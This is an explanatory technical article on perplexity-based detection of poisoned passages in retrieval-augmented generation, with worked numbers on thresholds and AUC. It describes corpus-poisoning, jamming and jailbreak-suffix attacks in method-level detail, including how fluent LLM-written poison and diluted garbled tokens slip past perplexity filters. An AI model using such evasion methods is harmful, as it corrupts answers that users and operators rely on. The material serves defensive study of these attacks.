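# Detecting Poisoned Retrieval Passages with Perplexity, and Why Windowed Perplexity Misses Them

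## Poisoned passages and how a detector is judged

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers questions using passages fetched from a document collection, the corpus, and not from its training alone. Bing's search assistant and Google's AI Overviews are well-known examples. An attacker can target the corpus with a poisoned passage, a text placed or altered there so that the system fetches it and gives a different answer. Some detectors look for these passages using perplexity, a number that rises as a text becomes less probable under a language model. The method suits poisoned passages that read as gibberish, as the early ones did. Many later ones read as ordinary prose, so a detector's results depend heavily on how the attacker made the text.

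### From question to answer

*Confundo* (2026) divides a RAG system's operation into an ingestion phase and a serving phase. During ingestion, which begins before anyone asks a question, the system cuts each new document into short chunks and indexes them. Most modern systems do this by computing a vector, called an embedding, for each chunk. During serving, the system takes a question and produces an answer.

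Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, break the serving phase into two steps. First the retriever, the component that ranks passages, encodes the question $Q$ as a vector and compares it with the vector of every passage $T_i$:

$$S(Q,T_i)=\mathrm{Sim}(f_Q(Q),\,f_T(T_i)),$$

where $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the two encoders and Sim is usually a dot product or a cosine. It returns the $k$ passages with the highest scores. Then the language model receives the question, those $k$ passages and a fixed instruction, and writes the answer. With $k=5$ and the Wikipedia corpus of Natural Questions, a standard question-answering benchmark, the model sees five passages out of 2,681,468.

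Many people can add text to such a corpus. Anyone can edit Wikipedia or publish a web page, and an insider can add a file to a company's private collection. *Machine Against the RAG* (Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov, 2024) also lists reviews, social media posts and customer feedback. An attacker using these routes doesn't need to see the other documents in the collection, and may never see them.

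### Two conditions for a working attack

A poisoned passage has to do two things. The retriever must rank it among the top $k$ for the question (the retrieval condition), and the language model must give the attacker's answer once the passage is in front of it (the generation condition). Zou and colleagues tested texts that meet one condition without the other. They injected five passages for each of 100 questions and counted how many of the five the retriever returned and how often the model gave the chosen wrong answer. On Natural Questions the results were:

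| Injected text | Share of injected passages retrieved | Attacker's answer given |
|---|---|---|
| The question itself, nothing else | 100% | 3% |
| Tokens optimised for retrieval only | 99% | 1% |
| A fluent false statement only | 48% | 69% |
| A plainly worded instruction containing the question | 73% | 62% |
| The question followed by a fluent false statement | 96% | 97% |

The conditions are less separate than they appear in the table. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of longer questions, the fluent false statement alone was retrieved 99% of the time and produced the wrong answer every time. A text about the right subject is often similar enough to the question to be retrieved without repeating it. Kumar and Sahaym (2026) found something similar on Natural Questions in *Ranking Is Not Deciding*. When they deleted the question from the front of the PoisonedRAG passages, the retriever still returned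 93% of them. Their corpus had only 24,295 documents and they took the top ten, so the passages had much less competition than in the original experiment. Still, an attacker can often drop the repeated question with only a modest loss of effectiveness, which also removes an easy clue for a detector.

### How attackers make the text

The gibberish comes from optimisation. Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, wanted passages that a retriever would return for many questions at once, including questions the attacker had never seen. They sorted a set of training questions into clusters and built one passage of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each cluster $\mathcal{Q}$, aiming for

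$$a=\arg\max_{a'}\frac{1}{|\mathcal{Q}|}\sum_{q\in\mathcal{Q}}E_q(q)^{\top}E_p(a').$$

The attack searches for the passage whose vector has the largest average inner product with the vectors of the cluster's questions. The search begins with an ordinary passage from the corpus. At each of 5,000 steps, it picks one token at random, uses the retriever's gradients to shortlist replacements, and looks for the swap that raises the average most. This method is called HotFlip. The objective doesn't reward grammar, so the resulting passages are mostly ungrammatical. A passage aimed at basketball questions contains "rookie" and "bulls", but also "bracelet", "elk" and "parades".

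Against Contriever, a retriever trained without labelled question-passage pairs, 50 such passages reached the top 20 for 99.4% of unseen Natural Questions queries. In corpora they were not built for, the same 50 reached the top 20 for 94.1% of questions in a financial collection, 97.2% in one from the forum Quora, and 69.6% in a collection of arguments. The abstract's claim that 50 passages mislead more than 94% of questions in unseen domains is based on the financial and Quora results. All the cross-domain figures are for the pre-trained Contriever only. On Natural Questions, 50 passages succeeded on 19% to 34% of queries against DPR and ANCE, retrievers that learn from labelled pairs, and on none against BM25, which ranks by word overlap. "Mislead" here means only that a passage appeared in the top 20, and text of this sort hardly ever changes the answer by itself, as the table above shows.

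Li, Eustratiadis and Kanoulas (2025), in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, re-ran the original code and largely confirmed the main results. The exception was the fine-tuned version of Contriever, where a single passage succeeded on 48.4% of queries, compared with 0.5% in the original paper. They suspect a typo. They also cut the computing time for each passage from four hours to fifteen minutes. The attack was less effective against newer retrievers, although it still worked on one of them, Dragon+, when the attacker had full access to the model. Passages built against one retriever almost never worked on another.

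*On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, tested the attack on retrievers built from large language models. With 50 passages on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded on 94.8% of queries for Contriever, 5.2% for Qwen3 and none for GTE. It succeeded more often against some of the newer models on HotpotQA, reaching 43.8% for Linq. All these tests used HotFlip, so they do not show that the newer retrievers resist passages optimised by other methods. *TROPT* (2026) applied an optimisation method from work on jailbreaking language models and reached success rates of 72% to 76% on two other retrievers, one of them an OpenAI model available only through its API. It aimed ten passages at a small set of target questions, so its percentages are not directly comparable with the others.

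PoisonedRAG instead uses a language model to write the poisoned text. Zou and colleagues build each passage from two pieces, $P=S\oplus I$, where $S$ is meant to get the passage retrieved and $I$ to change the answer. For $I$, they ask GPT-4 for about 30 words that would lead a reader to the chosen answer. They check that a model shown only this text gives that answer, and try again if it doesn't. This takes fewer than three attempts on average. Their example is a short, readable notice that Tim Cook has left Apple to run OpenAI.

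The choice of $S$ depends on whether the attacker has access to the retriever. Without access, the attacker uses the question itself as $S$, because no other text resembles it more closely. The resulting passage is fluent throughout. With access, the attacker starts from the question and uses HotFlip to swap tokens and raise the similarity score further. This produces a passage with scrambled text at the start and clean prose after it, a difference that matters for any detector that scores parts of a passage separately.

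Small details in how poisoned passages are built can decide whether a detector appears to succeed. Kumar and Sahaym built a deliberately crude reference test that checks little more than whether a passage contains the target question word for word. On Natural Questions, it caught every PoisonedRAG passage, but it missed 88% of them after they removed the question from the front and changed nothing else. Each measurement used only 40 questions, but sampling error is unlikely to explain such a large drop. At least 8 of the 21 published defence evaluations they surveyed used poisoned passages that contained the question.

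Some attackers do not bother with false evidence and write an instruction: when someone asks this question, give that answer. Such a sentence is grammatical and ordinary in its wording. It works only if the language model obeys commands that it meets inside retrieved material, and developers now train models not to. A detector that looks for commands has an easy job here and a much harder one with quiet changes of fact. *Trustworthy RAG* (2026) reports a detector, not based on perplexity, that caught all the injected instructions in a test on secure-coding rules. It caught 58.3% of the passages in which the attacker had swapped one named thing for another, and none of the subtly altered ones. (The percentages fit a test with 12 poisoned cases among 80, so the middle figure is probably 7 of 12.)

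Other attackers want the system to give no answer. In what Shafran and colleagues call jamming, one added "blocker" document makes the system reply that it lacks the information or that answering would be unsafe. A business with bad reviews might want this, and a refusal is harder to fact-check than a false claim. Like PoisonedRAG passages, the blockers begin with the target question, and the rest takes one of three forms. The first is a direct instruction to refuse. The second is text written by a language model, such as a remark that details of a film's location are elusive. Neither has unusually high perplexity. The third is made by starting with a row of exclamation marks and swapping in tokens by trial and error, keeping those that push the system's reply towards a refusal, without access to the system's internals. These optimised blockers stopped the system answering between 28% and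 73% of the questions it had answered before, depending on the model and the data. The model-written blockers were less effective in nearly every setting.

### Where a detector can sit

A detector can check documents as they enter the corpus, or it can check the few passages the retriever returns for a question. Kumar and Sahaym also list defences that act while the model generates its answer or afterwards. A perplexity filter needs only the text, so it suits either of the two earlier stages.

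Checking at entry takes one computation per document and doesn't delay queries. However, the detector must check the entire corpus, and it has to do so without the user's question. In a system that takes in documents continuously, *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) identifies intervals in which unvetted material can already be retrieved. Chunking can also be a problem, because the model may eventually receive only a fragment of the document that the attacker submitted. *When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) points out that production systems usually chunk documents and then re-rank the results with a second model, while earlier attacks commonly assumed neither step.

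A detector that runs after retrieval can check exactly the passages the language model is about to receive, and it can use the question. It also adds delay to every request. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, scoring ten candidate passages with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, took about half a second per question on a desktop processor.

### Error rates, ROC curves and AUC

A detector gives each passage a score and flags those above a threshold. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean passages it flags. The false negative rate (FNR), or miss rate, is the share of poisoned passages it does not flag. Operators usually choose the threshold using clean text. For example, to aim for an FPR of 1%, they set it at the 99th percentile of clean scores.

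Suppose five clean passages score 20, 25, 30, 40 and 90, and five poisoned ones score 35, 60, 80, 95 and 200.

| Threshold | Clean passages flagged | FPR | Poisoned passages missed | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0 of 5 | 0% |
| 50 | 1 of 5 | 20% | 1 of 5 | 20% |
| 100 | 0 of 5 | 0% | 4 of 5 | 80% |

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the share of poisoned passages caught, 1 − FNR, against the FPR as the threshold varies. The area under the curve, called the AUC or AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned passage scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counting half. In the example, the poisoned passage scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, so the AUC is 0.84. The AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect detector.

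An acceptable FPR depends on when the detector runs. If it checks passages as they enter the Natural Questions corpus, an FPR of 1% means flagging about 26,800 clean passages. Even if it also caught all 500 passages added by an attacker, fewer than 2 in every 100 flagged passages would be poisoned. If it runs after retrieval with $k=5$, the same FPR means that roughly one question in twenty would lose a clean passage, provided the errors are independent.

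A deployed filter needs a threshold, but the AUC doesn't depend on one. Kumar and Sahaym padded poisoned medical passages with shuffled words until they were as long as clean ones, then ran their own detector on them. Its AUC was still 0.953, but at the threshold already in use it missed 98.6% of the poisoned passages. Moving the threshold to allow an FPR of 5% reduced the miss rate to 32.1%, so much of the failure came from the choice of threshold, which the AUC doesn't reflect. A miss rate without its FPR is no more informative, because a filter can get a miss rate of zero by flagging every passage. Of the 21 published evaluations in Kumar and Sahaym's survey, 12 give no FPR at the threshold the defence uses.

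## Computing a perplexity score and flagging high values

A perplexity detector scores a passage by running it through a language model, called the scoring model, and converting the resulting probabilities into a single number. The scoring model can be the same model that answers the questions, but it is often a smaller and older one.

### From token probabilities to one number

Given the tokens of a text so far, a language model assigns every token in its fixed vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "The capital of France is", most of the probability should go to "Paris" and hardly any to "bracelet". To score a text, the detector moves through it from left to right and records, at each position, the probability the model assigned to the token that is actually there.

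Write $p(x_i\mid x_{<i})$ for the probability of token $i$ given all the earlier ones. For a text of $n$ tokens, the log-perplexity is

$$L=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i}),$$

and the perplexity is $\exp(L)$. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, a documentation page for a widely used software library, gives the same definition. Each token adds the negative logarithm of its probability, which is 0 for a token with probability 1 and rises without limit as the probability approaches 0. Dividing by $n$ turns the sum into an average, so a text doesn't score higher merely because it has more tokens.

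Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.02. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 0.69, 1.39, 2.30 and 3.91. Their average is 2.07, which gives a perplexity of about 8.0. If the last token is replaced with one whose probability is 0.0001, its value becomes 9.21, the average rises to 3.40 and the perplexity rises to about 29.9, so a single token nearly quadruples the score.

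A model that spread its probability evenly over eight tokens at every step, always including the right one, would also give a perplexity of 8. People therefore usually interpret perplexity as the number of equally likely options that would produce the same uncertainty. The lowest possible value is 1.

The first token has no earlier text to predict it from, so many programs skip it. This is probably why Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, got no valid score for one-word chat messages such as "Hi" and "Yes". A text may also be too long for the scoring model to process at once. *Luminol-AIDetect* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2026), a detector of machine-written text, handles this by sliding a 2,048-token window along the text in steps of 1,024 and counting each token once. This still produces one score for the whole text, whereas windowed perplexity scores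 each short stretch separately.

Hugging Face notes that perplexity is not well defined for masked language models such as BERT, which fill in blanks using the words on both sides. DPR and Contriever, two of the retrievers discussed above, build on BERT, so a system that uses them needs another model for the filter. The model that writes the answers is one candidate. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), an account of defences for Google's Gemini models, points out that such a model computes the probabilities anyway, so a careful implementation might add no overhead. However, those probabilities depend on the text before the passage in the prompt, so they will differ from the ones the same model gives to the passage alone.

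### Papers that use "perplexity" for log-perplexity

Papers disagree on whether "perplexity" means $L$ or $\exp(L)$. Alon and Kamfonas use $\exp(L)$, as do Shafran and colleagues. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* describes its windowed perplexity as an average of per-token log-likelihoods, with no exponential. Zhong and colleagues plot the average log-likelihood, which is $-L$, so suspicious texts score low on their scale.

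Log-perplexity and perplexity give the same AUC and the same set of texts above a given percentile, because the exponential keeps texts in the same order. Fixed thresholds do change. For example, a threshold of 4 on log-perplexity corresponds to 54.6 on perplexity.

Average perplexity depends on whether the log-perplexities or the perplexities themselves are averaged. Suppose two texts have log-perplexities of 2 and 6. The average is 4, which corresponds to a perplexity of 54.6. But the texts' perplexities are 7.4 and 403.4, which average 205.4. A few extreme texts can therefore account for most of a published mean perplexity.

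### Why optimised text scores high

HotFlip picks tokens for similarity to the target questions, even if they are unlikely to follow the preceding tokens, and most tokens in the vocabulary are very unlikely at any given point. The scoring model was trained on a great deal of ordinary prose, in which people choose words that fit. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) states that perplexity rises immediately when a text is ungrammatical or does not follow from what came before.

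Random text gives an idea of how high the score could go. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, and the average of $-\log p$ over the whole vocabulary is at least $\log 50{,}257 \approx 10.8$, however the model distributes its probability. Tokens drawn uniformly at random therefore have an expected log-perplexity of at least 10.8, which corresponds to a perplexity of about 50,000.

Optimised texts in the published tests mostly score in the hundreds or low thousands, partly because many also contain ordinary text, such as the target question at the front of a blocker document. The search method can also keep the score down. Shafran and colleagues sampled replacement tokens by their frequency in Wikipedia text, after removing the 100 most common, so very rare tokens seldom came up.

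Perplexity measures how predictable a text is, not whether it makes sense. A row of exclamation marks means nothing, but after the first few the next one is easy to predict. Alon and Kamfonas found that attack prompts ending in 20 exclamation marks, the starting point of the search they used, had perplexities below 18. They also found that sensible text can score high, including short phrases, misspelled English, words in other languages, mathematical expressions and program code. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* warns of false positives from code, mathematics and web addresses. It also reports that a perplexity threshold worked extremely well against an attack that produced unreadable tokens but poorly against one that produced readable text.

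### Choosing a threshold

The simplest rule is to set the threshold at the highest score in a set of clean texts. *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* uses this rule, so none of its reference prompts are above the threshold. If the set has $n$ texts, a new clean text from the same source has a probability of $1/(n+1)$ of scoring higher than all of them, so a set of 100 gives an expected FPR of about 1%. Because the threshold depends on one text, a single page of code in the clean set could raise it above the score of every poisoned passage.

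*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (2023) criticised earlier work for not explaining how to choose the threshold in a principled way. It proposes scoring a set of clean records and picking a threshold that flags no more than a chosen share of them, such as 1%. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (2025) applied this rule to the log-perplexity of 100 clean samples from each of two collections of tool descriptions, the texts an AI agent uses to decide which program to call. When scoring each description as a whole, the filter flagged 1.01% of clean descriptions in one collection and 0.85% in the other.

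Those rates are close to 1%, but a sample of 100 doesn't guarantee that. A 1% limit allows one flagged text in 100, so the lowest permitted threshold is the second-highest score. A new clean text from the same source exceeds that score with probability 2/101, or about 2%. The true FPR also varies from sample to sample and would exceed 4.7% for about one in twenty samples of this size. With 1,000 clean texts and ten allowed above the threshold, the expected rate is 1.1%.

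An operator who has examples of attacks can use them along with clean text to choose the threshold that best separates the two, as Alon and Kamfonas did. That threshold suits the attacks in the sample, but another kind of attack may have a quite different range of scores. Rules that use only clean text avoid this problem because they control only the FPR, but they can't be used to estimate how many poisoned passages the filter will miss.

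### Why a threshold does not carry over

A perplexity threshold is specific to the scoring model it was set for. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) used GPT-2 to score 100 randomly chosen clean documents from FiQA, a financial question-answering collection, and got a mean perplexity of 46.6. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) used Llama-2-7B, a larger and newer model, to score 488 clean FiQA documents and got a mean of 20.1. The samples differ, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. A threshold of 40 would be about twice the Llama-2-7B mean but below the GPT-2 mean.

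*An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) lists this lack of comparability among its objections to computing perplexity with large language models. Differences in practice make the problem worse. According to the survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024), papers on attacks typically compute perplexity with the model under attack, while papers on defences more often use one strong model for every prompt. Two papers can therefore correctly report quite different perplexities for the same prompt.

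Part of the difference comes from the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Suppose two models give a passage the same total log-probability, −60, but the first model's tokeniser cuts it into 20 tokens and the second's into 30. The first model has a log-perplexity of 3 and a perplexity of 20.1, while the second has a log-perplexity of 2 and a perplexity of 7.4. The models predict the whole passage equally well, and the scores differ only because the formula divides by a different $n$.

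Subject matter has a similar effect when the scoring model stays the same. With Llama-2-7B, *Beyond Explicit Refusals* reports a mean perplexity of 13.3 for clean Wikipedia passages from HotpotQA and 20.1 for FiQA. The FiQA scores also had a standard deviation of 13.9, so many legitimate financial texts score far above the average. An operator who set a threshold using Wikipedia passages and then added financial posts to the corpus should expect many more false positives.

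La Cava and Tagarelli fit a separate score distribution for each of eight kinds of text, including news, recipes and poetry, rather than using one threshold for all of them. Their detector compares a text's perplexity before and after shuffling its sentences. Its results still depended on which model computed the perplexity. When they repeated their experiments with GPT-2 in place of the larger GPT-Neo, the false positive rate rose by 0.061 from close to zero, meaning the detector flagged about six more of every 100 clean texts. Performance also fell on languages other than English, which they attribute to GPT-2's mostly English training data.

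Length also affects perplexity, even though the formula takes an average. Tokens late in a sentence are easier to predict because the model has more context for them. *An Information-Theoretic Approach for Detecting Edits in AI-Generated Text* (2023) shows that longer sentences therefore tend to have lower log-perplexity, and recommends comparing each sentence only with others of the same length. It adds that the first sentence of a paragraph tends to score higher than the ones after it. This suggests that a RAG system needs a new threshold when its chunk size changes, since shorter chunks contain a larger share of tokens with little context.

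This affects how to read published error rates. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) used a fixed threshold to test a non-perplexity detector on documents of different lengths. The AUC stayed at 0.9978 or higher, but the FPR rose with length. The paper concludes that in such a test F1, a common summary of a detector's errors, reflects where the threshold sits and not how good the detector is. The same caution applies to a perplexity filter calibrated on one collection and tested on another.

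### Three early successes

Alon and Kamfonas tested perplexity on jailbreaks, prompts that get a chatbot to comply with requests it would normally refuse. They used GCG, a token-swapping search related to HotFlip, to add suffixes to 67 harmful requests, which gave 1,407 prompts. They set aside a few that still ended in the starting row of exclamation marks, which didn't work as an attack. All the others had a GPT-2 perplexity above 200, and nearly 90% of the full set scored above 1,000. For comparison, they scored about 175,000 ordinary prompts, including questions about passages, programming tasks and messages from real chats. Some of these scored ten times as high as the attacks.

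The high-scoring ordinary prompts were mostly very short. The attacks were longer, because each consisted of a complete request with a suffix added. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier made of many small decision trees on two features, perplexity and length in tokens. They compared it with plain thresholds using the F2 score,

$$F_2=\frac{5\,TP}{5\,TP+4\,FN+FP},$$

where $TP$ is the number of attacks caught, $FN$ the number missed and $FP$ the number of ordinary prompts flagged. A missed attack costs four times as much as a false alarm. The test data also included 23 jailbreaks written by people.

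| Detector | F2, all attacks | F2, optimised attacks only | Ordinary prompts flagged (inferred) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity above 400 | 83.3% | 87.0% | about 230 to 270 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 87.2% | 91.6% | about 20 to 80 |
| Classifier on perplexity and length | 94.2% | 99.1% | 1 |

Alon and Kamfonas do not print the last column, because their table of errors covers only the attack prompts. Its counts are derived from the F2 scores and the number of attacks in the test set, assuming the plain thresholds caught none of the human-written attacks. The threshold of 400 raised about 250 false alarms on roughly 26,000 ordinary prompts, an FPR of about 1%. That is a large number of false alarms relative to the 359 working optimised attacks in the test set, which fits the paper's description of false positives as a significant challenge. The threshold of 1,000 raised far fewer false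 alarms but missed between 6% and 9% of the optimised attacks.

The classifier caught 355 of the 359 optimised attacks and none of the 23 human-written ones. In the paper's text, every miss is a human-written prompt, but its table includes four optimised ones. So the classifier's success depended on two conditions: the attacks had a long unreadable suffix, and the ordinary prompts with high scores tended to be short. The second condition probably holds less well in a RAG corpus, where chunking makes passages more similar in length. A later paper, *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information*, looks for individual improbable tokens instead of scoring the whole prompt.

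Zhong and colleagues tried the idea on retrieval passages in an appendix to their paper on corpus poisoning. They used GPT-2 to compute the average log-likelihood of ordinary Wikipedia passages and of 10 passages they had optimised against Contriever, and report that this score separated the two groups almost perfectly. They give a plot but no threshold or error rate. The sample of poisoned passages is also very small. Even if a filter caught all ten, a true miss rate of up to about 26% would be compatible with the result at 95% confidence.

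Still, there is good reason to expect a clear separation here. HotFlip could replace any token in a passage, so no fluent section was left to lower the average. A passage that also had to change the answer would usually need some readable text. Zhong and colleagues warn that an attacker could add a preference for natural language to the optimisation.

Shafran and colleagues ran a larger test on their blocker documents, which make a RAG system refuse to answer. They used Llama-2-7B to score about 680 optimised blockers and 250 clean documents, with five clean documents for each of 50 Natural Questions queries. The mean perplexity was 15.93 for the clean documents and 290.64 for the blockers. The blockers all target the same 50 queries, with versions for six language models and three kinds of refusal, so they are less varied than 680 unrelated documents would be.

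The paper calls the filter effective but reports an AUC of 0.05. That would mean a blocker scored higher than a clean document in only 5% of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the two means. The calculation most likely treated clean documents as the class to detect, which would make the AUC in the usual direction about 0.95. That still leaves some overlap, possibly because the search stops early if the system replies that it doesn't know. A blocker that succeeded quickly might still consist largely of the easily predicted exclamation marks it started from.

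The test's result applies only to blocker documents made by swapping tokens, because the test did not include the other two kinds, which are direct instructions and texts written by a language model. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* used the same scoring model on fluent poisoned passages for Natural Questions and obtained an AUC of 0.548, barely better than chance.

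## Why the perplexity of a whole passage misses poisoned text

The early tests worked because the attacks contained a lot of text that no person would write. A filter that gives the whole passage one score has more trouble when most of a poisoned passage reads normally. Averaging dilutes any garbled part, text from a language model tends to score low, and clean passages vary so much that a moderately high score is weak evidence of poisoning. Often more than one of these problems applies to the same passage.

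### Averaging dilutes a garbled stretch

Take a passage of 200 tokens. Suppose 180 of them are ordinary prose with an average negative log probability of 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and an attacker has swapped in the other 20, which average 8 nats. The log-perplexity is

$$L=\frac{180\times 3+20\times 8}{200}=3.5.$$

A passage made only of the ordinary prose would have a log-perplexity of 3.0, which is a perplexity of about 20. The 20 swapped tokens raise the perplexity to about 33, although scored alone they would have a perplexity of nearly 3,000.

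More generally, if a share $s$ of the tokens averages $d$ nats more than the rest, the perplexity rises by a factor of $e^{sd}$. In the example, $s=0.1$ and $d=5$, so the factor is about 1.65. For a given $d$, the factor depends on the share of garbled tokens rather than their number. The same 20 tokens would give a 50-token passage a perplexity of 148 and a 1,000-token passage a perplexity of 22. Some detectors therefore score short stretches separately.

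A score of 33 is not unusual in many collections. It is less than one standard deviation above the mean for the clean FiQA documents in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*.

Real attacks can involve shares this small. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied agents that run many web searches and write a report with citations. In one experiment, they simulated an attacker adding about 130 words to the end of Reddit threads with a median length of about 1,000 words, so the addition made up roughly 12% of a typical page. When a search returned such a page, the three agents mentioned the attacker's product or service in 30% to 53% of their reports. A single perplexity score for the page would have changed little even if the added words had been clumsy.

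Averaging explains less about PoisonedRAG, whose passages are short. One example, from the version of the attack that has access to the retriever, opens with "chanting when? someone doing se se come out sounded" and continues with 32 words of clean prose about the iPhone SE. The garbled part is 9 of the 41 words, or 22%. If clean words score 3 nats each and garbled words 8, as before, the garbled part would triple the passage's perplexity, which a filter might well detect. Yet Zou and colleagues found that passages of this kind were only slightly easier to detect than their fully fluent ones. Several of the garbled words come from the question itself, so they may score below 8 nats each. The prose after them may also have lower perplexity than ordinary text to begin with.

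### Text from a language model is predictable

A language model usually generates text by choosing among tokens to which it assigns high probability. Another model trained on similar material tends to assign high probability to the same tokens, so the text gets a low perplexity. Human writing is less predictable because people make more unusual choices, make typing errors, use slang and leave sentences unfinished.

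If the rest of a passage has low perplexity, the passage can contain some garbled tokens and still score about the same as clean text. Suppose a language model wrote the 180 ordinary tokens in the example, and they averaged 2.5 nats instead of 3. With the 20 swapped tokens still at 8 nats, the log-perplexity would be 3.05 and the perplexity about 21. A clean passage averaging 3 nats throughout would have a perplexity of about 20.

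Zou and colleagues computed perplexity for every clean text in each of their three corpora and for all their poisoned passages, then plotted ROC curves. To catch most of the poisoned passages, the filter also had to flag a large fraction of the clean texts. They suspect this is because GPT-4 wrote the false statement and, when the attacker has no access to the retriever, the text before it is a normal question. Optimising that opening text raised the AUC a little, which they take as a sign that it harms the passage's quality, but not substantially.

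They did not test that explanation by changing who wrote the false statement. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) offers a rough comparison. Its attack uses the same opening as PoisonedRAG but a hand-designed ending, and its passages had higher GPT-2 perplexity than PoisonedRAG's.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* used language models to write nearly all of each poisoned document. Its attack aims for what the paper calls a soft failure, in which the system discusses the question fluently but never answers it. Each document starts with the target question, followed by a linking passage that introduces the topic and a final part that suggests, for example, that the sources disagree. A language model rewrites the final part for up to ten rounds, and the attack keeps the versions that bring the system's answers closest to a chosen level of vagueness. With Contriever as the retriever, the attack caused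 soft failures on 87% to 97% of Natural Questions queries, depending on which model wrote the answers.

This procedure does not reward low perplexity. It relies on the language model to keep the text fluent, and the resulting documents still had low perplexity. An attacker can therefore get past a perplexity filter without knowing that one exists.

*GraphRAG under Fire* (2025), which attacks systems that organise their corpus as a network of entities and relationships, starts from the opposite assumption. It cites earlier work for the claim that text from language models tends to have higher perplexity than human text, which would make its poisoned text easier to detect. The results gave this little support, with an AUC of 0.53 for text from GPT-4o and 0.68 for text from a Llama model. Catching 80% of the Llama text meant flagging 60% of the clean text.

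Both claims can hold, because the comparison depends on the human text. A well-edited encyclopedia article may be as predictable to a scoring model as anything another model writes, particularly if the scoring model was trained on that article, but a forum post is less predictable. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* reports measurements of both cases.

### Clean passages have a wide range of scores

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* used Llama-2-7B to score its poisoned documents and the clean passages retrieved for the same questions. After removing duplicates, the results were:

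| Collection | Clean passages | Mean perplexity, clean | Poisoned passages | Mean perplexity, poisoned | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 495 | 29.0 | 275 | 12.2 | 0.548 |
| HotpotQA | 477 | 13.3 | 236 | 13.1 | 0.760 |
| FiQA | 488 | 20.1 | 275 | 11.4 | 0.197 |

The mean perplexity of poisoned text barely differs between collections, ranging from 11.4 to 13.1, while that of clean text ranges from 13.3 to 29.0. The AUC therefore varies from 0.197 to 0.760 mostly because the clean text differs. The clean financial posts probably account for most of the low FiQA figure, since the poisoned FiQA documents score only slightly lower than the poisoned documents in other collections. The paper instead attributes the figure to its optimisation, which it says makes the documents unusually coherent and well suited to finance.

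The means and the AUCs seem to contradict each other. On Natural Questions, the clean mean is more than twice the poisoned mean, yet the poisoned passage scores higher in slightly more than half of all pairs. On HotpotQA, the poisoned passage scores higher in 76% of pairs even though the means are nearly equal.

A few very high clean scores would explain both. Suppose five clean passages score 9, 10, 11, 12 and 25, and every poisoned passage scores 13. The clean mean is 13.4, slightly above 13, but each poisoned passage scores higher than four of the five clean ones, so the AUC is 0.8. The Natural Questions figures fit this pattern, since the standard deviation of the clean scores is 101.1, more than three times their mean, while that of the poisoned scores is only 2.1. Because the poisoned scores are so close together, an AUC of 0.548 implies that roughly half the clean passages score below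 about 12.

This also helps explain why clean Natural Questions passages had a mean perplexity of 15.93 in Shafran and colleagues but 29.0 in the other paper, even though both used the same scoring model. The samples differ, and a handful of extreme passages could produce the whole gap. Mean perplexity is therefore a poor guide to how well a filter will work.

The typical clean passage from Natural Questions or HotpotQA, both based on Wikipedia, is about as predictable to Llama-2-7B as the poisoned text, or more so. On these collections, the poisoned passages therefore score among ordinary clean passages and don't stand out as unusually fluent. The highest perplexities belong to clean text. A threshold set to flag 1% or 5% of clean passages is near the top of the clean range, where there are hardly any poisoned passages.

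HotpotQA has the best AUC of the three, but a usable filter would still be difficult to build. When a poisoned passage is compared with a clean one, the clean passage scores higher 24% of the time. If poisoned scores are as tightly grouped on HotpotQA as on Natural Questions, a threshold low enough to catch most of them would flag at least a quarter of the clean passages. The paper likewise concludes that any effective threshold would flag many legitimate documents.

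When clean documents vary widely in perplexity, a poisoned document can stay within their range even if the attack raises its perplexity. *Someone Hid It* (2026) describes an attack that alters individual documents to target retrievers built from language models. It compared the perplexity of each altered document with that of its original and of the full corpus, which had about 50,000 documents in each test. The attack raised the perplexity of every document it altered, but most stayed below the 100th-highest score in the original corpus, and none exceeded the highest.

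The paper concludes that perplexity detection doesn't work against its attack, but it tests the filter at a strict threshold. Flagging the top 100 of 50,000 documents gives an FPR of 0.2%. At an FPR of 1%, the threshold would be the 500th-highest score, and more of the altered documents might exceed it. The result does show that the earlier rule, which sets the threshold at the highest clean score, would have caught none of the altered documents.

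### When poisoned text scores lower than clean text

On FiQA, a randomly chosen poisoned document had a higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean one in only 19.7% of pairs, which is an AUC of 0.197. An AUC below 0.5 means the filter ranks texts in the wrong order more often than not. As its threshold drops from the top of the range, such a filter generally flags a larger share of the clean text than of the poisoned text.

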